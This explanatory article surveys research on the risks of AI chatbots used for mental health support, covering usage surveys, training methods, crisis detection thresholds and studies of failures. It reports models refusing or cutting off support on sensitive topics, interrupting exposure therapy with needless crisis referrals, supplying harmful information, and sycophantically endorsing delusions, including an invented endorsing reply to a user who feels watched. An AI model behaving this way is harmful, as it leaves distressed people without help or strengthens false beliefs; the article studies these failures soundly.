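# Risks of AI mental health support and how fine-tuned language models are used to study them

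## How language models came to be used for mental health support

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and a chatbot is a program that people converse with. Most well-known chatbots now run on large language models. People use them for help with homework, recipes and job applications, and also with insomnia, grief, panic and thoughts of suicide, whether or not the company built the chatbot for that. Clinicians and researchers worry that replies may overlook a danger or encourage a harmful belief. Researchers are increasingly trying to measure how often this happens and to find out what in a model's training causes it.

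People use three kinds of system for mental health support. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer requests on almost any subject. Companion chatbots, like those on the platform Character.AI, play a friend, partner or fictional character who keeps the user company. Purpose-built therapy chatbots offer exercises or conversation meant to relieve a mental health problem. Woebot, launched in 2017, is a well-known early example. Therabot, a later one, generates its own text and was tested in a randomised trial published in 2025.

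A user can turn an assistant into something like a therapist with a paragraph of instructions. The report *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, from the US broadcaster NPR, describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and used ChatGPT mostly for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. She also gave it a popular prompt from Reddit that set it up as "Harry", a personal therapist. Over several months she told Harry about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of a crisis line. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to people, but whether it did cannot be determined from a chat log. Rules for therapy products can miss this use. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, for example, covers products that companies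 design for mental health support or could expect people to use for it, but not general assistants.

### From scripts to generated text

Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, the first program of this sort, in 1966. Its rules looked for patterns in the user's sentence and turned it into a question, so "I am unhappy at work" might come back as "Why are you unhappy at work?" The rules imitated Rogerian therapy, in which the therapist mostly reflects the client's own words. *Large language models for mental health* (Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues, 2024) points out that ELIZA could do little more than rework what the user had typed. The early Woebot used lessons and replies that its writers had scripted from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy in which a person learns to notice the thoughts and habits that keep distress going, checks those thoughts against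 evidence and practises doing something different. The program chose among these scripted lines based on the user's answers. The failures of such scripts are often mundane, such as a reply that does not fit because the writers did not foresee what the user would say, and a clinician can read every line before users see it.

A language model generates its replies one token at a time rather than choosing from prewritten lines. A token is a word or a piece of a word; in an example from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, "antidepressants" splits into "antidepress" and "ants". Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats. It has no separate step for choosing the right response before it starts writing. Many newer models generate working text before the reply, but they produce that text in the same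 way.

Generating each reply lets a model respond to the user's specific message, but it also brings risks that a script does not have. No one reads the reply before the user does. The same message can get a sound answer one day and a poor one the next. Earlier messages are part of the input, so a long run of hopeless or delusional ones can shape later replies. The model also writes as fluently about drug dosages as about breathing exercises, whether or not the content is right.

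### Who uses chatbots for support, and why

One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The share falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Fewer people use chatbots for companionship, with only 7% doing so even among the youngest adults.

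Other surveys have found much higher figures. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports on a December 2025 survey for George Mason University, in which 53.6% of 507 US adults said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Chance alone cannot explain a gap that wide, since a random sample of 507 has a margin of error of only four or five percentage points. Differences in wording probably explain some of it, because a person who asks for a relaxation exercise is managing stress but may not call that emotional support. Differences in how the surveys found their respondents may explain more. The surveys also use different denominators. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who already used generative AI sought mental health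 support from it.

Use is growing fast among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, which the research organisation ran in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. About 63% of those who used chatbots this way had told no one, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND treats the 92% figure with caution because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

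The figures are lower for younger teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (PhillyVoice, 2026) describes a study of Americans aged 18 to 24 in which 34.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, 27% in the past month and 3.6% daily. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) puts the share in England at nearly 3% of surveyed adolescents. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the countries, and some may again be due to wording, since RAND's question is broad enough to include an ordinary bad day.

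Surveys vary in how many people they find using chatbots for mental health support, but they more consistently find higher use among people who are struggling. In the study that Gawel reported, almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress used it for this purpose. Sandle noted markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable adolescents in England, although the research suggested that they were using chatbots alongside ordinary sources of help, not replacing them. About one in four students surveyed at the University of Bath had used generative AI for mental health in the preceding six months, and dpa-AFX's *Study Reveals Growing Use Of AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (2026) notes that this was particularly common among students with very low well-being. The young American users whom PhillyVoice described were more likely than non-users to screen positive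 for clinically significant depression or anxiety. These findings do not show whether distress leads people to use chatbots, chatbots worsen distress, or both. But they do mean that an average over all users understates how often a model's reply reaches someone who is unwell.

In the study that PhillyVoice covered, the top reason people gave for using chatbots for support was constant availability, followed by feeling "less judged" than when talking to people. HealthDay (2026) summarised a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults that covered physical and mental health together. In it, 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults on health uses of all kinds, in which 28% wanted information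 quickly and 18% wanted information on matters they were uncomfortable talking about.

Public opinion of the practice is nonetheless more negative than positive. Kikuchi and colleagues also asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for depression, and 36% of adults answered hurt, while 17% answered help. For loneliness, 39% answered hurt and 19% answered help. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were even more negative about loneliness, with 49% answering hurt and 23% answering help. These answers are opinions about other people's use and don't measure its effects.

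### OpenAI's weekly shares

Surveys depend on what people will admit to an interviewer. OpenAI has the conversations themselves, and in October 2025 it estimated how many of them show signs of serious trouble. Its categories rest on several clinical terms:

- Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's own life. It ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan with the intent to carry it out.
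- Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting one's own body without intending to die.
- A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction, that contrary evidence does not shift and that the person's culture does not share. A sample conversation from OpenAI shows a user who is certain that aircraft overhead are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones.
- Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or badly disorganised thinking.
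- Mania is a sustained period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, in which a person may hardly sleep, talk without pause, feel capable of anything and take reckless risks. Severe mania can include psychosis.

The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Multiplying them by the number of weekly users gives the number of people they represent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

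| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

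The figures in the last column depend on the October shares still holding in February, which nobody outside the company can check. NPR (2026) still used the same shares for its estimates in September 2026. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

OpenAI's own detection produced all of these figures, using definitions that the company wrote and outside clinicians reviewed. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, and a hypothetical example illustrates its explanation. If 70 users in every 100,000 truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 63 real cases and about 100 false ones. The measured share would be more than double the true one. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. OpenAI's post includes neither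 error rate. The shares also don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems, since some of any 800 million people will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week.

The attachment row covers what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, which it identifies by signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that is hard to reduce and displaces other support or impairs daily life. The row needs separate caution because a detector working from messages has to infer displacement from what the user mentions.

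Risk detection is now used to respond to individual users as well as to compile statistics. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person the user has chosen when the system detects a serious safety risk. When NPR had a colleague open a new account, the app did not mention the feature until she asked about it.

### How training shapes the reply

Suppose a user types, "I haven't slept properly in weeks, I've stopped answering my friends, and I can't see the point of any of this." The message does not mention suicide, but a clinician would want to ask about it. How a model responds depends on several stages of training.

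Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous quantity of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. Training does this by reducing a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of that token's probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave the token a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. A model with only this training continues a user's message as it would any document. If the message expresses despair, the model might add more despair in the same voice, because diaries and forum posts often go on that way, or it might write a stranger's reply, which could be kind or cruel. Pre-training rewards likely text, which may not help the person who wrote the message.

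Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, with every token weighted equally. It then answers the message as an assistant would, and its answer depends on the examples. A model trained on examples from wellness articles may offer tips for better sleep, while one trained on examples written by clinicians may acknowledge the exhaustion, ask directly about thoughts of suicide and give a crisis line. More than 170 clinicians worked with OpenAI on its 2025 update, and some of them wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts.

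Reinforcement learning does without a model answer to copy. The model produces responses of its own, each receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Say it generates four replies to our user: sleep tips, a bare hotline number, a warm reply that asks about suicide, and a warm reply that agrees life is pointless. If the question about suicide scores highest, replies like it become more common. (Group-relative training, a method whose formula belongs with verifiable rewards, scores each reply against the others in its batch.)

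The score has to come from somewhere. With human feedback, people look at two replies to the same message and pick the better one. They cannot do this for the millions of replies that training generates, so developers train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, to predict their choices. The standard formula makes the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

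P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores mean each option has an even chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They commonly add a penalty for letting the language model drift too far from its starting version. Without this penalty, training can more easily end in reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose.

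A reward model is only as good as the preferences it is trained on. A clinician comparing the four replies would probably favour the question about suicide, while a lonely user tapping a thumbs-up button might prefer the reply that agreed. Developers can also take rewards from a fixed check against a known correct answer (a verifiable reward) or from another language model (AI feedback). But a reply to a despairing message seldom has a known correct answer, and another model's ratings reflect its own training. OpenAI found that even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether model responses to such conversations were desirable.

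## Missed danger and excessive caution

A reply to someone in distress can go wrong in two opposite ways. Missed danger means that the model does not detect that a person is at risk, or detects it but does nothing useful about it. Excessive caution means that the model refuses to talk, breaks off or sends the person elsewhere when help was appropriate. Missed danger does most harm in a crisis, a situation with a near-term risk of serious harm to the user or someone else. Excessive caution mostly affects people who are not in a crisis, but it also affects some who are. For example, a chatbot that tells a suicidal user only "I can't discuss this" is refusing to talk when help is appropriate and doing nothing useful about the danger.

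A reply can miss danger by including harmful content or by leaving out something the person needed. Harmful content adds to the danger, such as encouragement or information that a suicidal person could use. Examples of harmful omission are failing to ask directly about suicide or to give the number of a crisis line. A test that checks only for forbidden content will pass a reply that does no harm but gives no help.

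*Between Help and Harm* (2025) recommends that a reply to someone in crisis provide a helpline, ask whether the person already has a crisis plan, offer to make one if not, and give step-by-step guidance for the next hour or day. It adds that a paywall or usage cap should never cut off someone at risk mid-conversation.

### Dangerous answers and missing questions

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models against clinical guidance in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They drew 17 features of good care from ten US and British guidelines and therapy manuals, such as not enabling suicidal thoughts and not going along with delusions. With help from a psychiatrist on the team, they then wrote ten test messages, two each for suicidal ideation, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message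 had a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply was appropriate.

The researchers sent these messages to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, sometimes alone and sometimes after 50 or more turns of a real therapy transcript. They also gave the models instructions summarising the clinical guidance, to test them at their best. GPT-4o marked the replies, and two team members checked 100 of them and found almost perfect agreement.

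On average the models still replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time. Sixteen human therapists who took the test replied appropriately 93% of the time. The models handled mania well almost every time and suicidal ideation about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model handled delusions well only about 45% of the time.

In one of the suicide messages, the user mentions just losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone end their life. GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then answered the question. This reply would have passed a check for whether it recommended professional help. The researchers' own check tested only whether the reply supplied the information, so a model could pass by changing the subject without asking whether the user was thinking of suicide. The 80% figure therefore reflects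 harmful content more than harmful omissions.

Moore and colleagues also typed the ten messages into five chatbots that the public could use for therapy or support. About half of the replies were appropriate. Noni, from the counselling platform 7 Cups, was the only chatbot from a service dedicated to therapy, and it did worst, at around 40%. Only Noni and a "Therapist" character on Character.AI answered the dangerous question. With ten replies per chatbot, though, a single reply separates 40% from 50%. The messages were also deliberately unusual, and when the researchers inserted them into a transcript, they did not always follow from what the client had been saying.

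Omissions are easier to see when therapists answer the same messages as the chatbots. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scripts of five or six messages each. In one, a person is caught between a partner and disapproving parents. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists replied to both scripts in writing, as did the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Replika, Pi, Character.AI and Chai. Two raters then coded what each reply did.

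| Average per therapist or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The therapists also commented on the replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika as they read them. They liked the empathy and the way the chatbots reflected a client's feelings, but thought the chatbots gave advice before they had enough information. One therapist pointed out that Pi gave relationship advice with no information about whether the couple had been together for a week or three years.

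Therapists normally avoid telling clients what to do, but they become blunt in an emergency. They ask whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has attempted suicide before, and they may stay on the line until help arrives. The chatbots were directive about everyday problems but became tentative in the suicidal conversation, using phrases like "please don't hesitate to reach out". They did not make a proper risk assessment. Only three of the seven gave a specific phone number. Two of those gave it two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, while the third, Gemini, gave the US crisis line before the user had mentioned suicide and then repeated it.

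These crisis findings rest on one scripted conversation per chatbot. The script continued the same way whatever the reply, so neither a therapist nor a chatbot could learn anything by asking a question. Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for safe mental health conversations, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two scripts. The lack of risk assessment is harder to dismiss, because the therapists considered assessing risk a basic step with any suicidal client.

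### Ethical risks and stigma

Longer conversations reveal more kinds of failure. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to act as CBT therapists. The work took 18 months and covered 137 sessions, according to *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*. In 110 sessions, trained peer counsellors talked to the model as clients themselves. The other 27 were simulations that reused conversations from human counselling. Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports that there were seven peer counsellors and that three licensed clinical psychologists looked for ethical violations in a subset of the simulated chats.

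The result was a list of 15 ethical risks in five groups. The models gave standard advice that ignored a person's circumstances. They dominated the conversation or reinforced false beliefs, and they used phrases such as "I understand" that suggested a connection that was not there. Some replies showed gender, cultural or religious bias. The last group, on safety and crisis management, includes both errors defined above, which may feel much the same to the user. Models refused to help with sensitive topics and responded indifferently to suicidal thoughts.

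The list shows which failures can occur even when a model is instructed to follow an established therapy. It does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter these failures, and the seven trained counsellors do not represent those users. Human therapists commit some of the same violations, as Iftikhar acknowledges in Brown University's account, but a licensing board can hold therapists responsible, and no equivalent exists for chatbots.

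Moore and colleagues used a method from US public opinion surveys to measure language models' stigma towards people with mental health conditions. They wrote 72 short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, varying the person's gender, race and education. After each description, they asked the model 14 questions, such as whether it would work closely with the person or live next door to them, and how likely the person was to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. Nearly all the models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed any towards people with daily troubles.

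A language model has no neighbours or in-laws, so its answers to questions about them can only reflect learned associations. Moore and colleagues accept that these associations may not predict how the model treats a client. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) extends the method by looking for stigma in the reasoning that Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models write out alongside their answers. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), Moore says that "bigger models and newer models show as much stigma as older models". That holds within the Llama family, but GPT-4o showed significantly less stigma than two of the three Llama 3.1 models. The Stanford article also wrongly reports that therapy chatbots took this test, which the researchers gave to the underlying language models.

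### Newer models

Moore and Scholich tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates they found may not apply to current systems. The closest thing to a retest is *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of Slingshot's chatbot Ash that also put 30 suicide-related questions to newer general models. On the six questions clinicians rated very high risk, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 almost never answered directly, but GPT-5.1 did about 14% of the time.

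A person in danger needs more from a model than a refusal to answer, and models can also refuse too often. DeepSeek V3 gave no direct answer to 20 of the 30 questions, and at least 14 of those 20 were outside the highest risk category. Refusal may have been right for some of the 14 too, but a test of direct answers must also rate what the model said instead to distinguish sensible refusals from unhelpful ones.

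### Refusals and interruptions

The same model can be too open about one question and too guarded about another. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 RAND study by McBain and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide at different levels of risk. Gemini would not directly answer how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, but both ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal different methods are. Making ChatGPT more cautious or more open across the board could not have fixed both of its problems.

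Caution also varies within a conversation. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study from the Brown group, found models that refused to continue support when a user disclosed substance use, self-harm or certain disorders, but agreed too readily with other harmful behaviour. Caution varies between generations of a model too. In the 30-day test from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Claude Opus 3 mentioned professional help on one day, while each of the Claude 4.5 models told the user to take a break from the chatbot on 23 to 28 days.

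Not everyone experiences redirection as a failure. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said in retrospect that ChatGPT had been right to direct them to help. Another avoided the US crisis line because it had once checked their location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. The paper also notes media reports of families who called for mental health assistance and were sent police. The mental health professionals in the study generally supported referral. They recognised that a user might take it as the chatbot giving up on them, but thought that letting a model handle a crisis was riskier.

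### When therapy requires distress

In some treatments, a comforting reply is the wrong one. Prolonged exposure is a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, a condition in which a traumatic event keeps coming back in memories or nightmares and the person tries to avoid anything that recalls it. Avoidance brings short-term relief, so the person never finds out that they can bear the memory. After preparation, the therapist has the client recount the memory aloud in detail, which is called imaginal exposure, and afterwards they discuss what came up. During the exposure, the therapist says little and occasionally asks the client to rate their distress as a number. The client learns by experience that they can survive distress without someone else soothing it. If the therapist interrupts to calm the client, the client escapes the memory once more.

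In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would interrupt exposure therapy. They took 250 client turns from a dataset of synthetic exposure sessions and had four models reply as the therapist: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. In one scene, a client relives a car crash, frozen in the road and shaking. The reference reply, from a system trained on the therapy's protocol, only asks for a distress rating. Qwen's reply assures the client that they are safe in the room and begins a breathing exercise. Gemini's does much the same and also suggests calling emergency services or a crisis line if things become unmanageable.

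Three language models acted as judges and scored the replies against written criteria. Almost all replies acknowledged the client's distress, but many were poor therapy. The judges flagged between 139 and 173 cases of premature calming for each tested model except Sonnet. They flagged another 274 cases in which a model brought crisis services into the exercise, only two of them from Sonnet. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the client's memory as if it were happening now. In one of these, it told a client recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

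The researchers then ran a second test with 146 exercises from CBT, in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. In another 29 exercises, they added distressing statements to the client's message, such as that the client had been having thoughts of self-harm. The table shows the judges' average scores, where 1 is best.

| Model | Exposure: routine (12 turns) | Exposure: near crisis (175) | Exposure: imminent risk (6) | CBT: original (146) | CBT: with added distress (29) |
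|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The exposure columns show how well the reply fitted the therapy, and the CBT columns average several measures. The paper emphasizes a "crisis cliff", a sudden collapse in performance when risk is imminent, but that column is based on only six turns. The paper also reports two different scores for Sonnet on those turns, 0.72 in this column and 0.33 elsewhere. The near-crisis column is more reliable, and it shows that three of the four models did clearly worse there than on routine turns.

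All the scores depend heavily on which model judges the replies. When rating whether a reply was good therapy, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. They differed because Opus penalised replies that interrupted the exposure, while GPT-5.4 rated replies as if they came from an ordinary supportive chat. Opus's ratings fit the protocol better, but no clinician checked which model was right.

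A more basic objection to the CBT result is that, by many clinicians' standards, Sonnet's reply was arguably better than the ones that scored higher. Sonnet lost points mainly because it acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, which counted as interference under the rubric. Yet the therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues complained that chatbots did not ask enough about suicide, and many clinicians would want to follow up with a client who had just mentioned self-harm.

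### Whether safety training is to blame

Suhas and colleagues blame safety training in the title of their paper. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to reassure people, reduce distress and recommend crisis services, and that models carry these habits into therapies where the habits do harm. The explanation is plausible, but testing it requires comparing the same model before and after safety training, with everything else held constant. If the model interrupted exposure therapy more often after safety training, the training would be the likely cause.

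The study instead compares four finished models from four companies, which differ in size, training text, fine-tuning examples and probably much else. A model could also have learned to suggest slow breaths from wellness advice in its pre-training text, or from supervised examples unrelated to safety. GPT-OSS-20B left some exercises unfinished, which the paper attributes to avoidance of distressing content, but a small model may also produce incomplete text for technical reasons.

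The pattern across models does not fit the explanation very well either. The paper reports that the models ranked the same in both therapies, but the table shows otherwise. Sonnet was best at exposure but fell behind Qwen and Gemini on the harder CBT exercises, where those two hardly changed. If safety training generally tends to disrupt therapy, the disruption did not appear in the same models both times. Within the limits of its judges, the study establishes that several 2026 models interrupt an exposure exercise with comfort and crisis line numbers, but it does not establish which stage of training causes this.

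A general assistant also has less information than a therapist, who has assessed the client, agreed to the exposure and can see the client's face. When the assistant receives a present-tense account of an assault, the account may be a memory, a piece of fiction or a call for help. In the study, earlier turns made clear that the client was in therapy, so a model that treated the assault as happening now had ignored the evidence. Without those turns, it would be sensible to ask whether the person is safe.

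### Detection, crisis messages and transfer

Developers can add a classifier, a program separate from the language model that estimates how likely each message is to signal a crisis. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the system takes a prearranged action, such as adding a crisis line to the model's reply, replacing the reply with a message that a person wrote in advance, or alerting someone who can step in.

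*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. At any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, one system bypassed ChatGPT and showed scripted messages with crisis lines. A clinician can approve every word of a script, which was the main advantage of older chatbots, but the user gets a standard text when a personal reply may matter most. Another chatbot, Clare R, passes both the user's messages and its own replies through a filter that deliberately flags too much, and people then review what was flagged. Therabot also had a crisis classifier, and during its trial clinicians read all of its messages to correct any errors.

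Olisaeloka and colleagues found that human oversight was limited, most arrangements for referring people in a crisis were underdeveloped, and few studies tracked harm systematically. Recorded failures included a chatbot missing suicidal thoughts. A larger review that Suhas and colleagues cite found that only 18% of studies of chatbots that talk to clients included procedures for detecting acute risk.

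Giving someone a phone number also doesn't transfer them to a person. Several therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues pointed out that a person in acute distress may not read a long message or be able to look up a number. The researchers recommend what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which whoever is helping stays with the person until someone else has taken over. OpenAI's Trusted Contact goes further than providing a number by alerting a person the user has chosen, but it is not a warm handoff. Some recent laws require companies to have a crisis protocol, but a protocol still needs a rule for when to act.

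### What the threshold costs

Suppose a service has a million users in a given week and 0.15% of them are in danger, so 1,500 people are in danger and 998,500 are not. The percentage is only an example, but it matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

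With 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the detector flags 1,485 of the 1,500 people in danger and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 people, or 1%. About 13% of the 11,470 people it flags are in danger. As in the earlier example of detecting psychosis or mania, false alarms outnumber real cases because so few users are in danger.

Developers can raise the threshold to cut false alarms or lower it to miss fewer people. The strict and loose settings below are invented to show the effect.

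| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | In danger, flagged | In danger, missed | Not in danger, flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 99.8% | 1,350 | 150 | 1,997 | 40% |
| Middle | 99% | 99% | 1,485 | 15 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Loose | 99.8% | 95% | 1,497 | 3 | 49,925 | 3% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 135 more people in danger and adds 7,988 false alarms, or about 59 for each person found. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds only 12 more people and adds 39,940 false alarms, or about 3,300 for each. Someone who thinks missing one person is as bad as 1,000 false alarms would therefore choose the middle threshold. No calculation can determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed person, but every threshold implies an answer, even if the developer hasn't stated it.

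The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what the system does after it flags a message. If the chatbot asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", a person who isn't can say no and carry on, so a false alarm does little harm. If the system ends the conversation, the person loses the help they came for and may not raise the subject again. A call to the emergency services can bring police to the door of someone who was quoting a song lyric. For people in danger, the milder responses are riskier, because a crisis line at the bottom of a reply may do little for someone who needs another person straight away.

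Human review avoids some of these problems but is expensive. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 11,470 flagged users, one week's flags would take about 1,900 hours, the work of nearly 50 full-time staff. A service with 800 million weekly users would need around 38,000 full-time reviewers. If a detector judges single messages, every message is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

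One way to ease the conflict is to use several thresholds with different responses. The model could respond to a weak signal by asking a direct question and continuing the conversation. If the answer clearly indicated risk, it could offer a crisis line and help with a safety plan. It would alert another person only if there were strong evidence of immediate danger. Each step gives the system more information before it does anything drastic. This works only if the model asks the question well and the user answers honestly, and the user may have chosen a chatbot to avoid having that conversation with a person.

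## Agreement that strengthens delusions and harmful plans

A person can be in danger without writing anything that a crisis detector would flag. Someone who thinks the neighbours are sending them signals, or that they have just solved physics, may sound excited rather than desperate. The main risk in these conversations is sycophancy, because a model that agrees or flatters can strengthen a false belief.

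Early research measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader form called social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters the user. Researchers find this form harder to measure because there is often no fact to check the reply against.

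### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a belief

Sycophancy can look like empathy because both make a reply sound supportive. Suppose a user writes, "The people across the street are watching me. They moved their lamp so I'd know. I haven't slept for three nights." The replies below are invented.

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Endorsing | "That sounds terrifying. Moving the lamp does seem like a signal, and you're right to trust your instincts. Note down every time it changes, and we can look for the pattern." |
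| Dismissive | "Nobody is watching you. People move lamps all the time. You need to see a psychiatrist." |
| Clinically sound | "Three nights without sleep, feeling watched, sounds frightening and exhausting. I can't tell why the lamp moved, and there may be an ordinary reason. Do you feel safe right now? Have you had any thoughts of hurting yourself or anyone else? I'd like you to talk to a doctor today. Is there someone you trust who could stay with you?" |

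The endorsing reply begins with as much empathy as the sound one, but it goes wrong by accepting the lamp as a signal. It then gives the user a task that will produce more "evidence". The dismissive reply is probably right about the lamp, but contrary evidence does not change a delusion, and a user who feels mocked may stop confiding in anyone. The sound reply takes the fear and lack of sleep seriously without agreeing about the cause. It also allows that the user may be right, because some people really are being watched and a chatbot cannot check.

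### How the belief could grow

Several writers have proposed that a chatbot and a user can build up a delusion between them. In the lamp example, it would happen like this:

1. The user states the belief that the lamp is a signal.
2. The model accepts it and adds something, such as the idea that the timing follows a pattern.
3. The addition stays in the conversation history.
4. The model generates its next reply from a text in which the signals are already an established fact, so a reply that builds on them becomes more likely. The user, who has been watching the lamp as suggested, comes back with new observations, and the process repeats.

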